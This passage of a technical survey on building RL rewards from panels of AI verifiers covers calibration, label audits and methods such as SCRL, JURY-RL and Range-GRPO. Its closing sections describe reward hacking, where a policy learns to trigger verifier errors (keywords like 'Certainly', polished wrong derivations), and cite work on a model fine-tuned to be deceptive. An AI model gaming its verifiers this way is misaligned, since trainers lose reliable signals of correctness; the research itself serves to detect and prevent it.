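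| 8B, GPQA | 28.3% | 37.8% | 40.5% | 47.1% | 35.9% |
| 8B, GPQA Diamond | 28.3% | 38.4% | 42.7% | 46.5% | 34.3% |
| 8B, MATH-500 | 49.9% | 75.2% | 83.9% | 74.8% | 88.0% |
| 8B, MMLU College | 64.1% | 81.9% | 84.9% | 85.7% | 80.4% |
| 8B, MMLU-Pro | 46.6% | 67.2% | 69.8% | 67.2% | 65.2% |

With the larger model, FUSE and Weaver score about the same, and their difference on GPQA Diamond is less than one question. With the smaller model, their averages are also nearly equal, but Weaver leads by 6.6 points on GPQA and FUSE leads by 9.1 on MATH-500.

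Logistic regression had the best average with the larger model, 82.7% against 81.9% for FUSE, and was also best on MATH-500 with both models. It doesn't assume that the verifiers are independent, so it can learn from the labels which ones are redundant. But it needs enough labels. On GPQA with the smaller model, it did worse than plain averaging. In tests by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, logistic regression with labels for only 1% of the questions picked a correct response for 70.5% of MATH-500 questions, below the 78.0% for a single response.

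The labels also have to match the questions. Lee and colleagues mixed 100 questions from each of the five benchmarks and gave Weaver 25 labelled questions, all from GPQA. With the smaller model, Weaver scored 58.4%, compared with 64.2% for averaging and 65.2% for FUSE. Weaver still scored lower than averaging when the labels came equally from all five benchmarks. FUSE can fit each question separately, which probably helps on mixed pools, and training sets are often mixed.

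All these methods struggle on harder questions. Lee and colleagues sampled 50 responses from Gemini 3 Pro to each of 649 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by experts, and used seven models as verifiers. A response picked at random was right 52.1% of the time. FUSE's pick was right 54.3% of the time and logistic regression's 53.4%, but averaging (51.4%) and Weaver (51.2%) did worse than random.

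FUSE beat the random pick by about 14 questions out of 649. A single score on that many questions has a standard error of about two points, so the order of the methods could easily change on another sample. The results show more clearly that none of the methods achieved much. A perfect selector would have scored 100%, because Lee and colleagues had removed every question without a correct response.

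On 123 problems adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist, averaging and FUSE tied at 63.8%, ahead of Weaver at 62.1% and logistic regression at 60.2%. The nine verifiers were about equally good and their mistakes were nearly independent, so there was little to gain from weighting them differently. Averaging takes no extra work, and a trainer should always include it in the comparison.

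### Why a good selector can be a poor reward

Selection depends only on which response has the highest score. Training uses the score of every response. Suppose a policy gives ten responses to a prompt, four of them correct, and the trainer uses the combined score directly as the reward in GRPO:

| Responses | Correct? | Combined score | Advantage from ground truth | Advantage from the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
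| 1 | yes | 0.95 | +1.22 | +2.13 |
| 3 | yes | 0.30 | +1.22 | −1.29 |
| 6 | no | 0.60 | −0.82 | +0.29 |

The score passes the selection test on this prompt because the top-scoring response is correct, but as a reward it would push the policy in the wrong direction on nine of the ten responses. The three correct responses with low scores might use an unusual but valid method that most of the verifiers reject. If so, training would gradually remove that method from the policy.

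A selection test also can't measure how the score behaves when all the responses to a question are wrong, because every selector then fails. This happened on 19% of the GPQA questions with the larger Llama. In training, a ground-truth reward would be 0 for every response to such a prompt, so GRPO wouldn't update the policy. A combined score that varies among the wrong responses pushes the policy towards the most convincing one. All-wrong groups are more common in training because the groups usually have fewer than 100 responses. If a policy solves a prompt 5% of the time, 66% of groups of eight contain no correct response.

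Easy prompts hide problems too. Almost any selector does well on the many MATH-500 problems that the larger Llama nearly always solves.

Selection is stricter than training in one respect. A single wrong response that the verifiers score too highly can rank first out of 100 and make the selection wrong for that prompt, even if the score ranks the other 99 perfectly. In training, that response would be one bad update among many.

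A better test for a reward is to take every pair of one correct and one wrong response to the same prompt and count how often the correct one scores higher. Random scores would give about 50%. In the example, the correct response scores higher in only 6 of the 24 pairs, or 25%. A trainer can also compute the advantages for each labelled prompt twice, once from the ground truth and once from the combined score, and count how often the signs agree. Both checks use the same reference answers as the selection test, and neither requires updating the policy.

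### What a few labels buy

Labels improve the estimate of the base rate. With fifty random MATH-500 problems instead of five, its standard error falls from about 14 percentage points to between 4 and 5.

The labels also show which of the two mirror-image solutions is right. Ten are enough if the panel has a very accurate verifier. With a weak verifier, whose accuracy is 60% under one solution and 40% under the other, choosing correctly with 98% confidence takes about a hundred labels from separate prompts.

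Labels are also needed for calibration. A score is calibrated if 80% of the responses with a score of 0.8 are correct, and likewise at every other level. Selection can't test this, because any adjustment that keeps the scores in the same order leaves every pick unchanged. A common adjustment is

$$\text{logit}(p') = a \cdot \text{logit}(p) + b$$

where logit(*p*) is the logarithm of the odds *p*/(1 − *p*), and the trainer chooses *a* and *b* to fit the labels. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0, a probability of 0.97 becomes 0.85, and 0.90 becomes 0.75. This would be exactly the right correction if half the responses were correct and every verifier had an identical twin in the panel. Counting each vote twice squares the odds, and halving the logarithm undoes it. When only some verifiers have twins, no single value of *a* corrects every response. Nor can calibration repair a score that ranks long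 wrong responses above short correct ones, since it doesn't change the order.

### Calibrate the panel or choose the best judges?

A trainer with a few dozen labels could also use them to find the most accurate verifiers and drop the others. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) compared this with keeping the whole panel and using the labels for calibration. The comparison used four benchmarks in which judges, in panels of 38 to 174, pick the better of two responses.

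Before calibration, dropping the less accurate judges helped. On JudgeBench, whose pairs have objectively correct answers, the five most accurate judges were right on 79.3% of pairs, compared with 73.9% for the whole panel. After calibration, the whole panel gave better probabilities than the top three or top five judges on all four benchmarks, though the top ten did slightly better than the whole panel on LLMBar.

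Li scored the probabilities by log loss, the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability given to the true answer. On RewardBench, the whole panel reached a loss of 0.01 with 75 labels, while the top five judges needed more than 300. The calibration method, which fits three parameters, worked poorly with fewer than about 30 labels.

The reported losses look implausibly low. Each pair on which the probability favours the wrong answer adds at least ln 2, or about 0.69, to the total loss before averaging. The reported loss of 0.016 on JudgeBench therefore means the calibrated panel was wrong on at most 2.3% of pairs, but the same panel was wrong on 26% before calibration. Adjusting a single score with three parameters shouldn't be able to remove nearly all of those mistakes. Until somebody explains the discrepancy, the sizes of the gains deserve little weight.

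Li's theoretical argument is sounder. With unlimited labels, an extra judge can't make the best calibrated prediction worse, because the calibration can give it no weight. A judge that is right 30% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, since the calibration can reverse its votes. If the judges' mistakes are independent, only a judge that is right exactly 50% of the time adds nothing.

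This seems to conflict with Weaver, which gained accuracy by dropping verifiers. But Weaver estimates nearly everything from agreement, and a bad verifier can distort those estimates for the others. Labels show directly how informative a bad verifier's votes are. So it makes sense to drop doubtful verifiers while estimating accuracies from agreement, and to consider bringing them back if there are enough labels to calibrate them. Li's experiments don't test this combination, and they cover comparisons between two responses, not verdicts on single responses.

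### Auditing unanimous votes

Mistakes that the whole panel accepts don't show up in the votes, so a trainer has to use labels to estimate how common they are.

Suppose the trainer labels 100 unanimously accepted responses, drawn at random, and finds no errors. If a share *e* of all such responses is wrong, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *e*)¹⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest error rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

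$$(1-e)^{100} = 0.05, \qquad e = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} = 0.0295$$

With no errors in 100 labels, the error rate is below about 3%. As a rule of thumb, the limit when there are no errors is 3 divided by the number of labels, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 labels with no errors. One error in 100 labels raises the limit to 4.7%, and two raise it to 6.2%.

The calculation assumes that the 100 responses are independent, so each should come from a different prompt. If they all come from ten prompts, and the panel is either always right or always wrong on each prompt, the 100 labels give no more information than ten would, and the limit is 26%.

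A low error rate in an audit can still hide a systematic error. An error rate of 3% could mean scattered mistakes, or it could mean that the panel is always wrong on one topic that makes up 3% of the accepted responses. A trainer who suspects a particular topic or type of response should audit it separately. If an audit turns up an error, someone should check the reference answer before attributing the error to the panel.

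With 33 verifiers, unanimous votes may be rare. The trainer can then audit the responses with the highest combined scores instead.

### Dividing a label budget

Labels on doubtful responses settle cases that the panel couldn't, but they don't show whether the highest scores are calibrated, so a trainer also has to label some high-scoring responses. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) proves that the best policy for combining a cheap verifier with an expensive one has two thresholds. It accepts responses above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and uses the expensive check only in between. The theorem is about which responses to accept, not which to label, but its proof shows that the cheap verifier's value depends on its calibration.

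A budget of 200 labelled prompts could be divided like this:

| Prompts | How to choose them | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | at random | base rate, choice between mirror-image solutions, calibration |
| 50 | at random | test of selection, ranking and calibration |
| 100 | at random among unanimous acceptances | audit |

The first two groups have to stay separate, because a score will look better than it is on the labels the trainer used to adjust it. Fifty prompts are enough to show that a score is reversed or useless, but not to choose between two good ones, because the standard error of selection accuracy can be as high as 7 points. For proofs and essays, somebody has to grade each response separately, so ranking tests in particular take much more work.

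## Turning the combined score into a reward

A panel's votes give a probability that a response is correct. To turn this probability into a reward for GRPO, a trainer can round it to 1 or 0, use it unchanged, or leave out responses with intermediate probabilities. The trainer can also replace GRPO, either by training on pairs of better and worse responses or by fine-tuning the policy only on responses that the panel accepts.

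### Hard and graded rewards

Suppose the policy gives four responses to a prompt, and three verifiers with balanced accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 vote on them. As in the earlier example, Bayes' rule converts the votes into probabilities of 0.87, 0.69, 0.31 and 0.03 that the responses are correct. A hard reward is 1 if the probability is above one half and 0 otherwise, while a graded reward is the probability itself.

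| Probability correct | Hard reward | Advantage from hard reward | Advantage from graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 1 | +1.00 | +1.21 |
| 0.69 | 1 | +1.00 | +0.66 |
| 0.31 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.50 |
| 0.03 | 0 | −1.00 | −1.36 |

The hard reward pushes the two doubtful responses as strongly as the two clear ones. It is also sensitive to estimation errors near the threshold. In the earlier example, overestimating the base rate by 10 points raised a probability from 0.31 to 0.62, which would change the hard reward from 0 to 1.

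There is a good theoretical argument for the graded reward. If the probabilities are calibrated, a response's probability minus the group's mean probability equals the expected difference between its ground-truth reward and the group's mean ground-truth reward. But this equality no longer holds once GRPO divides by the standard deviation. For example, if four responses have probabilities of 0.08, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.03, and their correctness is independent, there is an 84% chance that all four are wrong. The graded reward still gives the first an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58, the same as if the first were certainly correct and the others certainly wrong. The hard reward gives all four an advantage of zero.

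Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division, would give the first response an advantage of only 0.04. When the rewards are probabilities, a trainer should therefore use Dr. GRPO or skip groups whose probabilities hardly differ.

### No reward when agreement is weak

A response with a reward of 0 still counts toward the group mean, unlike a response with no reward. If the trainer gives a reward of 1 to the response that scored 0.87 and 0 to the other three, the response that scored 0.69 gets an advantage of −0.58, the same as the one that scored 0.03. To abstain on the two doubtful responses, the trainer has to remove them from the group before computing the mean.

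Abstaining makes the pseudo-labels cleaner but leaves fewer of them. In the earlier table of 10,000 responses, a hard reward with a threshold of one half is wrong on 7.7% of responses. If the trainer keeps only responses whose probability of being correct is above 0.9 or below 0.1, 76% remain and the error rate drops to 2.3%. But only half of the correct responses then earn a reward, and the policy may have the most to learn from the other half.

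In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested an ideal form of abstention. They trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics, using each model's own majority answers as pseudo-labels. Accuracy rose and then fell sharply. When they used the true answers to remove every wrong pseudo-label, training remained stable.

In practice, the trainer doesn't know which pseudo-labels are wrong, so the practical method uses ground-truth labels for 20% of the prompts. A small classifier trained on these labels estimates how reliable the other pseudo-labels are. The method drops the prompts whose estimated reliability is too low and multiplies the advantages on the rest by that estimate. Multiplying the rewards instead would have no effect, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for each prompt, which would cancel the factor.

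To decide which prompts to label, Wang and colleagues estimate how much a wrong pseudo-label would distort the advantages. Their measure is the distance between the advantages from the pseudo-label and those from the true label:

$$s = \| A - \tilde{A} \|_2$$

In the 7^100 example, this distance is 1.83 when the pseudo-labels come from the three verifiers' majority and 4.47 when they come from the policy's own majority. A ground-truth label corrects more in the second case because the distance is larger.

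### SCRL: strict consensus and negative labels

*What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents SCRL, which decides without any labels when to abstain, using agreement among the policy's own samples. SCRL is meant to stop GRPO from reinforcing each response that agrees with a weak consensus more strongly than each response that agrees with a strong one. GRPO does this because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which enlarges the advantages when few responses earn the reward. If a share *f* of the group earns 1 and the rest earn 0, each rewarded response has an advantage of √((1 − *f*)/*f*).

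SCRL gives the most common answer a positive pseudo-label only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. It also gives an answer a negative pseudo-label if fewer than 12.5% of the responses reach it and the policy was at least as uncertain as average when it wrote those responses. Yan and colleagues measure uncertainty by the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many tokens.

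An answer with vote share *p* and average entropy *H* then earns

$$R = \begin{cases} p & \text{positive label} \\ p - 0.125 & \text{negative label} \\ 0 & \text{no label} \end{cases} \;-\; 0.1\,(H - \bar{H})$$

where *H̄* is the average entropy over all the responses to the prompt.

Suppose 32 responses split 14, 9, 6 and 3 among four answers. The top answer leads by 16 percentage points with 44% of the votes, so its reward is 0.44 before the entropy term. If the split is 12, 9, 8 and 3, the lead is only 9 points and no answer gets a positive label. The rarest answer may still get a negative label, with a reward of −0.03.

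That small penalty has a large effect. Without the entropy term, GRPO gives the three penalised responses an advantage of −3.11 and the other 29 an advantage of +0.32, whatever their answers. In this case, SCRL reinforces all the common answers without choosing among them.

Yan and colleagues trained on the unlabelled test questions themselves, as TTRL does. With 32 responses per question, their method brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to an average of 49.3% on five benchmarks, compared with 41.6% for TTRL. Most of the difference comes from Minerva, a set of science-based problems on which TTRL's training broke down. On the other four benchmarks, their method led by an average of 2.8 points.

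The smaller Qwen2.5-3B did worse on Minerva with SCRL (29.5%) than with TTRL (31.6%). Yan and colleagues think the small model lacked the necessary scientific knowledge, and that equivalent answers in different forms split its vote, so SCRL abstained too often.

They also removed parts of SCRL one at a time, using the 3B model:

| Version | AIME 2025 | AMC |
|---|---|---|
| Full SCRL | 8.4% | 41.5% |
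| No consensus thresholds | 3.9% | 41.8% |
| No negative labels | 1.2% | 37.7% |
| Fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1 | 5.1% | 39.8% |

The negative labels mattered most. The last row is some evidence for graded rewards, but AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so a gap of 3.3 points is about one question.

### Preference pairs and filtered fine-tuning

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, making the better response more probable relative to the worse one. A trainer can pair the responses with the highest and lowest probabilities of being correct. This requires the panel to rank the responses, but its probabilities don't need to be calibrated.

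If the two responses in a pair have probabilities of 0.87 and 0.03 of being correct, the chance that the preferred one is wrong and the other is right is 0.13 × 0.03, or 0.4%, assuming their correctness is independent. With probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31, it is 9.6%. Using only the highest- and lowest-scoring responses makes these reversals rare but ignores the other responses. A minimum gap between the two probabilities is also advisable, because with 0.08 and 0.03 both responses are wrong 89% of the time.

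Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, built such pairs from agreement between models. Their method rewards an answer for helping to predict other models' answers. A separate model, the "expert", estimates the probability of one participant's answer *A*ₜ before and after reading another participant's answer *A*ₛ, which earns

$$\log \Pr(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr(A_t)$$

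If the probability rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the answer scores log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. Training used DPO on 120,000 pairs, each made up of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to a question. The policy was an 8-billion-parameter Llama that earlier fine-tuning had made deceptive. This training recovered most of the lost truthfulness, even when the expert had only 135 million parameters.

Qiu and colleagues also prove that honest answers are an equilibrium, meaning that no participant expects to gain by answering dishonestly while the others are honest. No other equilibrium gives a higher reward. The proof assumes that all participants and experts share the same prior beliefs about how the answers are related. A second theorem relaxes this assumption for large and varied groups, but the result is only approximate.

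"Honest" here means a model reports what it believes, even if that belief is wrong. A misconception that all participants share helps predict their answers, so it can score well. The theorem also allows ties. If every participant swapped "yes" and "no" and the expert adjusted its predictions, the scores would be unchanged, much like the mirror-image solution in accuracy estimation.

Filtered fine-tuning is simpler. The trainer keeps the responses that the panel accepts and trains the policy to imitate them, with no penalty for the rest. In the table of 10,000 responses, a threshold of 0.5 keeps 85% of the correct responses, and 89% of what it keeps is correct. At 0.9, these figures are 50% and 97%. Rejecting a correct response only loses an example, whereas in GRPO it pushes the policy away from that response. But the policy never learns directly from its mistakes, and easy prompts supply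 most of the training data unless the trainer limits the number of responses per prompt.

### The peer-corrected reward

A policy can agree with an imperfect supervisor without having learned anything about the task. *Policy Learning Using Weak Supervision* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) corrects for this by measuring how often the policy agrees with the supervisor's signal for the same case, then subtracting how often it agrees with the signal for a randomly chosen case.

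In the paper's toy example, the supervisor recommends the actions 1, 1, 1, 0 in four situations. A policy that always chooses 1 agrees with 75% of the recommendations. It also agrees with 75% of randomly chosen recommendations, so its reward is 0.75 − 0.75 = 0.

A policy that copies all four recommendations agrees with the supervisor 100% of the time. If the policy's actions were paired with the supervisor's at random, they would match with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, so the policy's reward is 1 − 0.625 = 0.375. Copying is therefore still rewarded, even if some of the recommendations are wrong. With two possible actions, the corrected score is twice the covariance between the policy's actions and the supervisor's.

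For reinforcement learning, the peer-corrected reward is the noisy reward for an action minus a noisy reward drawn at random from other situations and actions. Let *e*₊ be the chance that a good action gets the low reward and *e*₋ the chance that a bad action gets the high one. Then

$$E[\tilde{r}_{\text{peer}}] = (1 - e_+ - e_-)\,E[r] + \text{constant}$$

From this, Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning, an older method that estimates the value of each action, converges to the best policy without knowing the error rates. The number of samples it needs grows by a factor of at most order 1/(1 − *e*₊ − *e*₋)². This is about 2 for a verifier with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and 25 if both are 0.6. For imitation with two possible actions, they prove that the policy's error rate falls in proportion to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of demonstrations.

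The proofs assume that *e*₊ and *e*₋ add up to less than 1, so the signal has to be better than chance. They also assume that the error rates are the same in every situation, which isn't true of a verifier with a length bias.

The correction also does little for GRPO, which already subtracts the group mean and so removes any constant. With the verifier that has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, correct responses earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.2. At a base rate of 0.3, the average vote is 0.41. Subtracting it changes the average rewards to 0.49 and −0.21, but the gap is still 0.7. Drawing a new random vote for every response would only add noise.

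Wang and colleagues tested the method on control tasks and Atari games, not language models. On CartPole, a pole-balancing task, the correction raised the average score from 185.5 to 191.8 when 40% of the rewards were reversed, but lowered it from 177.1 to 174.1 when 30% were reversed.

### JURY-RL: a vote followed by a proof check

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, use agreement only to choose which answer to check. The policy samples eight responses to a problem, and the most common final answer becomes the proposal. The system then tries to prove in Lean that this answer is correct:

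1. A language model translates the problem and the proposed answer into up to eight formal statements.
2. Another model checks whether the statements match the original problem and selects one.
3. A third model makes up to 16 attempts at a proof, and Lean checks each one.

If a proof succeeds, responses with the proposed answer earn 1 and the others earn 0. A failed search doesn't show that the answer is wrong, since the translation or the proof attempts may have failed. JURY-RL then uses a fallback reward called ResZero. Let α be the share of responses with the most common answer. For each of the other responses, let *z* be the share of its fellow dissenters that gave the same answer, and let *z̄* be the average of *z*. The rewards are

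$$r = \begin{cases} -c\alpha(1-\alpha) & \text{most common answer} \\ \alpha(z - \bar{z}) + c\alpha^2 & \text{any other answer} \end{cases}$$

with *c* = 0.01 in the experiments. The rewards in each group add up to zero.

Suppose four of the eight responses give answer A, three give B and one gives C. Then *z* is 2/3 for the B responses and 0 for C, and it averages 0.5 across those four responses. The rewards are −0.0025 for A, +0.086 for B and −0.248 for C, which GRPO turns into advantages of −0.02, +0.84 and −2.42. In this example, ResZero gives the most common answer an advantage close to zero, rewards the second most common and penalizes the least common.

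That choice is questionable because, in Chen and colleagues' own measurements, roughly 80% of the groups with a wrong majority contained no correct response, so the runner-up was usually wrong too. The fallback can also do harm when the majority is right. If seven responses give a correct answer that the prover can't prove, the one dissenting response gets an advantage of +2.65 and the seven correct responses get −0.38. Making *c* smaller doesn't help, because GRPO's division cancels it.

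#### Results

Chen and colleagues trained three policies on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset. The table gives average accuracy on nine benchmarks: five in mathematics, two in code, one in instruction following and one in general knowledge. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B, which also supplied the reference answers for distillation. Self-certainty and entropy reward the policy for being confident. CoReward takes majority votes across paraphrases of a question.

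| Training reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.0% | 28.0% | 29.5% |
| Ground truth | 35.6% | 31.5% | 43.9% |
| Distillation | 35.1% | 32.0% | 41.8% |
| Self-certainty | 29.8% | 28.4% | 41.0% |
| Entropy | 33.5% | 27.7% | 41.2% |
| Majority vote | 32.6% | 30.9% | 41.4% |
| CoReward | 34.7% | 30.5% | 41.3% |
| Judge | 34.0% | 30.9% | 41.6% |
| JURY-RL | 35.4% | 31.9% | 43.9% |
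| Proof check, zero reward if inconclusive | 33.5% | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Proof check, random reward if inconclusive | 30.1% | 27.8% | 37.0% |
| Proof check, majority vote if inconclusive | 28.3% | 30.6% | 34.2% |

JURY-RL roughly matches ground-truth rewards on these averages. For the 7B policy, training on ground truth scored higher on the five mathematics benchmarks (48.4% against 46.9%), but JURY-RL made up the difference on other benchmarks, mainly MMLU-Pro. In another table in the paper, JURY-RL leads by 1.5 points in single-attempt accuracy on the same five mathematics benchmarks. JURY-RL also kept more variety in its answers. With 4 to 16 attempts per question, depending on the benchmark, the 7B policy trained with JURY-RL solved 64.0% of the mathematics questions at least once, compared with 62.5% after training on ground truth.

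In the last row of the table, responses with the most common answer earn 1 whether the proof succeeds or is inconclusive. By the paper's formulas, this is the same reward as a plain majority vote, yet the scores are lower than with majority voting, by 4.4 points for the smallest policy and 7.3 for the largest. Either the two setups differ in some way that the paper doesn't describe, or results vary a great deal between training runs. If results vary that much, JURY-RL's lead of 0.7 to 1.9 points over a zero reward could be noise. A zero reward is simpler and avoids reinforcing the runner-up, so it seems the safer default.

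#### Where the proof check falls short

Lean accepts only valid proofs, but the proved statement may not match the original problem. On the training set, 84.5% of the answers that passed the Lean check were correct, compared with 75.9% of those the judge accepted. The Lean check passed 88.0% of the correct answers, and the judge accepted 96.1%. If half the proposals were correct, the Lean check would have rejected 84% of the wrong answers and the judge 69%. Chen and colleagues describe translation failures as conservative errors that only withhold rewards, but they also attribute most wrong acceptances to translation and consistency checking.

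The method also has limited coverage. At the start of training, 47% of the checks on the 7B policy were inconclusive, and after 400 steps 29% still were. The translator produced a valid formal statement for 95% of MATH-500 problems, but for only 74% of Putnam problems and 67% of AIME 2025 problems. The method therefore gives the fewest verified rewards on the hardest problems. It can't be used for essays or most scientific questions, because nobody can yet state them in Lean in a form that a prover could settle.

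Proof checking initially added 200 seconds to a training step that took about 100 seconds with ground-truth rewards, while the judge added 80. Later steps were faster because the policy repeats many answers and the system reuses its stored results. Checking the two or three most common answers instead of one didn't improve accuracy.

### Range-GRPO: rewards as intervals

*Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026) gives each response a range of possible rewards instead of a single number. A model estimates the reward, and the method compares such estimates with the true rewards on labelled responses. It then makes the range around each new estimate wide enough to cover at least 90% of true rewards on average, provided that the new responses resemble the labelled ones. As the policy changes, the method gives more weight to labelled responses that resemble the policy's current responses.

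Let *c* be the midpoint of a response's range and *h* half its width. For a group of *G* responses, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j \neq i} \frac{\lambda}{h_i + h_j + \lambda}\,(c_i - c_j)$$

where λ controls how strongly uncertainty reduces the weight of a comparison. If every range has zero width, this is the same as Dr. GRPO.

The paper gives an example with three responses and λ = 1:

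| Range | Midpoint | True reward | Advantage from midpoints | Advantage from ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 to 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.54 | +0.113 | +0.082 |
| 0.50 to 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.56 | −0.007 | +0.002 |
| 0.40 to 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.40 | −0.107 | −0.085 |

The response in the middle row has the highest true reward, but its midpoint is slightly below the group's average. Its comparison with the uncertain top response has a weight of 1/(1 + 0.35 + 0.03) = 0.72, and its comparison with the bottom response has a weight of 0.94. Its advantage is therefore

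$$\frac{0.72 \times (0.53 - 0.65) + 0.94 \times (0.53 - 0.43)}{3} = +0.002$$

An earlier method called UARM scales each response's advantage by that response's uncertainty, which can never change the advantage's sign. But the change here is tiny, and the top response is still reinforced the most. The paper's example from a real training run also has an advantage close to zero, so the sign changes alone probably don't explain the method's results.

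Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,024 labelled mathematics problems and 1,024 unlabelled questions from MMLU-Pro. Range-GRPO averaged 42.7% on mathematics and 56.6% on other subjects, compared with 39.1% and 50.0% for UARM. Training with labels for all 2,048 questions gave 41.9% and 57.8%.

This method is semi-supervised because it uses labelled problems. A trainer without labels could measure how much FUSE's probability for a response varies across groups of three verifiers, and use that spread as the width of the range. This range would have no guaranteed coverage and would be too narrow when the verifiers make the same mistake.

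## Which reward errors change what the policy learns

Any reward based on verifiers' votes is sometimes wrong. Some errors only slow training, while others teach the policy unwanted behavior. The effect depends on the error rate, which responses the verifiers get wrong, and whether the policy can learn to produce more of those responses.

### J and its threshold

GRPO can favour correct responses even when most of the rewarded responses are wrong. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct responses and 30% of wrong ones, and only 10% of the policy's responses are correct. Out of 1,000 responses, it accepts 90 correct ones and 270 wrong ones, so three of every four rewarded responses are wrong. But GRPO compares each response's reward with the average, which is 0.36. Correct responses average 0.9, or 0.54 above that, and wrong ones average 0.3, or 0.06 below it.

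The gap between the two acceptance rates is Youden's index:

$$J = \text{true-positive rate} - \text{false-positive rate} = 0.9 - 0.3 = 0.6$$

Youden's J equals 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the verifier's balanced accuracy, so the methods for estimating accuracy from agreement also estimate J. J doesn't depend on the base rate.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this into a theory of GRPO. In its simplest form, the policy answers a prompt either correctly or wrongly, and *w* is the probability of a wrong answer. With learning rate κ and reward standard deviation σ, this probability changes at the rate

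$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\kappa\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

J is the only factor on the right-hand side that can be negative, so its sign determines the direction of change. If J is positive, wrong answers disappear. If it is zero, nothing changes on average, and if it is negative, wrong answers replace correct ones.

The theory assumes that the verifier's errors depend only on whether a response is correct. It also assumes very small steps, fresh samples for every update, no penalty for drifting from a reference model, and a policy that sometimes answers correctly before training. Under these assumptions, these errors change how fast the policy learns but not what it eventually learns.

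The delay can be long, though. Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes about twice as many steps when J is 0.5. But for the verifier above, whose J is 0.6, their equation implies that reducing wrong answers from 90% to 1% takes about three times as long as with a perfect verifier, and reducing them to 0.1% takes nearly eight times as long. The verifier still rejects a tenth of the correct responses, so the reward stays noisy even when hardly any wrong responses are left.

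To test the theory, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped the test results at random. Each row of the table averages five runs of 1,410 steps. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the validation problems.

| J | Wrong responses accepted | Correct responses rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
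| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The threshold at zero is clear. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would eventually catch up.

At a J of 0.3, the strict verifier did better than the lenient one. Rad and colleagues connect this with their formulas for late training, but those formulas favour the verifier that never rejects a correct response, which is the lenient one. The start of training offers a better explanation. When 12.8% of responses are correct, J/σ is 1.56 for the strict verifier and 0.68 for the lenient one, because rewards for wrong responses make up most of the lenient verifier's variance. (Groups of eight responses narrow this difference but don't reverse it.)

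Random noise can still do harm. With a penalty for drift, the theory predicts that training settles short of full accuracy, and further short when J is lower. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. In one, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, close to its 75.9% without noise, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, although J was still 0.4.

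### What an average hides

J averages over all wrong responses, and training doesn't treat them as one group. Suppose a tenth of the wrong responses are polished derivations with a mistake near the end, and the verifier accepts 95% of them. It accepts only 10% of the other wrong responses and 90% of the correct ones. Then

$$J = 0.90 - (0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.9 \times 0.10) = 0.715$$

J is better here than in the opening example. But a polished wrong response earns 0.95 on average and a correct one earns 0.90, so the policy earns more reward by replacing correct responses with polished wrong ones.

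The damage appears late in training. Suppose a policy starts with 40% correct responses, 6% polished wrong ones and 54% other wrong ones, and each kind grows in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average. Accuracy rises to 82% as the easily caught mistakes disappear. It then falls, reaching 50% after a little more than six times as long as it took to peak. By the end J is negative, although the verifier hasn't changed. A trainer who measured J at the start and stopped checking when accuracy rose would miss the problem.

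### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the response is correct. The chance of a systematic error depends on something else about the prompt or the response, such as a keyword, so the policy may learn to trigger or avoid the error.

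They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a program can check exactly, and added one kind of error at a time to the checker. The table shows the share of new problems each model solved in a single attempt.

| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong responses | 82.2% | 87.4% |
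| Rejects a random 50% of correct responses | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct responses with a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and wrongful rejections mostly delayed learning, although OLMo still ended 13.5 points lower when the verifier rejected half of its correct responses. Wrongful acceptances did much more harm when the policy could trigger them.

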